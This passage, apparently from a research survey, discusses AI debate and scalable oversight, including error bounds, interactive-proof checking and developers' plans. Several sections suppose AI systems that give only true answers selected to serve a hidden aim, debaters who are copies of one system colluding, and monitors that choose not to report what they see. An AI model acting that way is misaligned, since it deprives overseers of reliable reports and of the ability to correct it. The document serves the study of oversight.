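Here ρ is the largest loss that one decision can cause, k is the number of decisions between updates, T is the total number of decisions, and ε is the error rate that remains after training. Dividing by T gives the average loss per decision, ρk/√T + ρε. As the system makes more decisions, the first term shrinks but ρε stays the same. An error rate of 1 per cent may be acceptable if the worst decision wastes a day of computing, but not if it could cause a catastrophe. The sketch therefore covers only low-stakes settings, and Buhl and colleagues say that the argument is not strong even in those settings with current techniques.

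### Correct answers that serve another aim

A system can also work against its users while giving only correct answers. Suppose a company asks a consultant to recommend reliable suppliers, and over the years she names only reliable ones, all owned by her relatives. Each recommendation would hold up in a debate about whether that supplier was reliable.

In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) also find, using a mathematical model, that debaters who report accurately and obey the rules usually still have some choice about which true things to say and how to present them. Debaters can use this freedom to serve other aims without changing the verdict, so a protocol that leads to correct verdicts does not control everything else the judge takes from the debate. Holland and colleagues propose an additional check that limits this freedom but does not remove it,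 and that requires more work from the judge.

*Unexploitable search*, a post by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, describes an AI adviser that suggests only sound experiments but never mentions what the people it advises have overlooked. One reader objected that debate can handle this case. If a critic can point out the omission and a person would recognise it as important, the adviser loses. Debate does not help if people would not see the problem even after the best possible explanation.

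The post proposes a further game to make an adviser's choices harder to exploit. Bob secretly picks a category of answers, and then Alice gives her answer. Bob wins if her answer falls in his category and he can produce a similarly good one outside that category. Alice's best defence is to vary her answers, which makes it difficult to serve the same hidden aim every time. The reader replied that Bob could also pick the category of harmless answers, which would push a harmless Alice towards harmful ones. The post's defenders expect Bob to prefer narrower categories, but have no experiments showing that he would.

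### When the debaters share an aim

This game, like debate in general, also fails if the debaters want the same bad outcome. The rules make the debaters' rewards zero-sum, but they cannot guarantee that the debaters care only about reward. If Alice and Bob are copies of one system with an aim outside the game, both have that aim, and either might accept a lower score to advance it.

A judge learns something when a critic fails to object, but how much she learns depends on whether the critic is really competing. Suppose a competing critic exposes 90 per cent of false claims and never objects to true ones, while a cooperating critic never objects at all. If c is the probability that the critic is cooperating, its silence has this likelihood ratio in favour of the claim:

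likelihood ratio = 1 / [c + 0.1 × (1 − c)]

The ratio is 10 if the critic is certain to compete, 3.6 if there is a 20 per cent chance that it cooperates, and 1.8 if that chance is 50 per cent. If the critic is certain to cooperate, the ratio is 1 and the judge learns nothing from its silence.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, raises the same concern about AI systems that monitor other AI systems, because a misaligned monitor might choose not to report what it sees. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained competed with the solver, but nobody had reason to think they shared a hidden aim with it, so the experiment is a poor guide to systems that do share one.

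### Why a human judge needs opponents

A single powerful but untrusted system can convince an efficient checker of any true statement in PSPACE, even without an honest opponent to challenge it. The method replaces logic with algebra. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the usual answers for 0 and 1, but the checker can also put in other numbers, such as 5. This helps because a false claim about a formula is wrong at almost every number the checker could try. For example, two different polynomials in one variable with no power higher than the tenth can agree at no more than 10 values. If the checker tests one value chosen at random from a million, an incorrect polynomial has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing.

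The algebra no longer works if one part of the formula is a person's judgment about whether an experiment supports a conclusion, because she can say what she would think if an assumption were true or false, but not if its truth value were 5.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, treat human judgment as a black-box oracle. A result relativises if it still holds when everyone involved can consult such an oracle. Results about debate must relativise if the judge is a person, because nobody can write her judgment out as a formula. The single-system result does not relativise, but the original debate result does, because the debaters only take turns choosing values and the judge only assesses the final position, using either a formula or her own judgment.

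| Questions the checker can settle | If she can write out the whole calculation | If it depends on human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One untrusted system | Two competing systems |
| NEXP | Two systems that cannot communicate, even if both are dishonest | Two competing systems that can question copies of each other |

The guarantees in the last column depend on competition between the debaters rather than on algebra, so a judge loses them if her debaters cooperate. A result that relativises can still fail in practice, because the oracle model leaves out human error and does not by itself limit what the debaters can work out. The requirement that a result relativise also matters less when a program can do the checking, as with a formal proof in mathematics.

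### Checking a single system

A person who cannot trust an opponent could question one system directly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proposes rules for doing this. The system makes a claim, and the person repeatedly chooses something to check and asks for the details she needs. She accepts the claim after enough passed checks and rejects it if any check fails or she runs out of rounds. She may ask for explanations, but they do not count as evidence. In ordinary consultancy, by contrast, a judge may accept a claim because the adviser sounded convincing.

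The guarantee depends on knowing how often a false claim could pass each check, whatever the system says. For example, Zhang and colleagues mention a test for whether two large tables of numbers were multiplied correctly. The checker multiplies the tables by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results, and a wrong product passes at most half the time.

People also make mistakes. Suppose that the person wrongly passes a failed check at most 5 per cent of the time, so that a false claim passes each round with a probability of at most 55 per cent. For a true claim, suppose that the system gives an adequate answer 98 per cent of the time and the person then checks it correctly 95 per cent of the time. These invented figures give the following limits:

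| Passed checks required | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Lowest chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 93% |
| 3 | 17% | 81% |
| 5 | 5% | 70% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 49% |

Each extra check protects against false claims but gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected, and tired reviewers make this worse. Zhang and colleagues show that several small checks can be more reliable than one large check for the same total effort, but only if splitting the work makes each check easy enough. They cite an earlier experiment in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges found some of the flaws, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable. Debate protocols that end with a person judging a single sub-claim may have the same problem.

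Debate needs an opponent who can find the flaw and wants to expose it. Checking a single system does not require such an opponent, but it does require a test that false claims are known to fail often enough. Such tests are easy to find in arithmetic but much harder to find for a claim such as that silicone causes autoimmune disease, where no random question about the argument has a known chance of exposing a mistake. Random checks also help little when only one detail is wrong. If a conference schedule breaks one of its 100 requirements, checking one at random finds the conflict 1 per cent of the time, so the organiser would do better to check all 100.

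Zhang and colleagues tested the exchange on difficult exam questions, with a second AI system taking the person's place. Answers accepted without revision were more accurate than the others for some pairs of systems, but not for all. In two further tests, the checking system rejected most deliberate defences of wrong answers. No people took part, so the experiments cannot show how reliably a person would do the checks.

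### What developers say about using debate

Shah and colleagues give debate a limited place in Google DeepMind's plans. They want feedback as good as a person could give if she understood all of a system's reasons for an answer and had unlimited time to reflect. One method they suggest is training two copies of a model to point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge. They add that people may be biased even on fairly simple questions, and that developers might have to model and correct for these biases.

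Shah and colleagues also plan for the possibility that this training fails. Their second line of defence is to treat the model like an untrusted employee, restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does. They call the whole approach a research agenda with many open problems. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk that credits a collaborator at Anthropic, also describes debate between AI systems under a human moderator as a research agenda.

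Google DeepMind has since used debate in an experiment, the mathematics training by Kenton and colleagues. In the sources cited here, no developer says that it uses debate to train its production models, though some may do so. Limited resources may be one obstacle. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* expects that making debate training work could take far more human effort and computing power, so it might suit organisations that have plenty of both.
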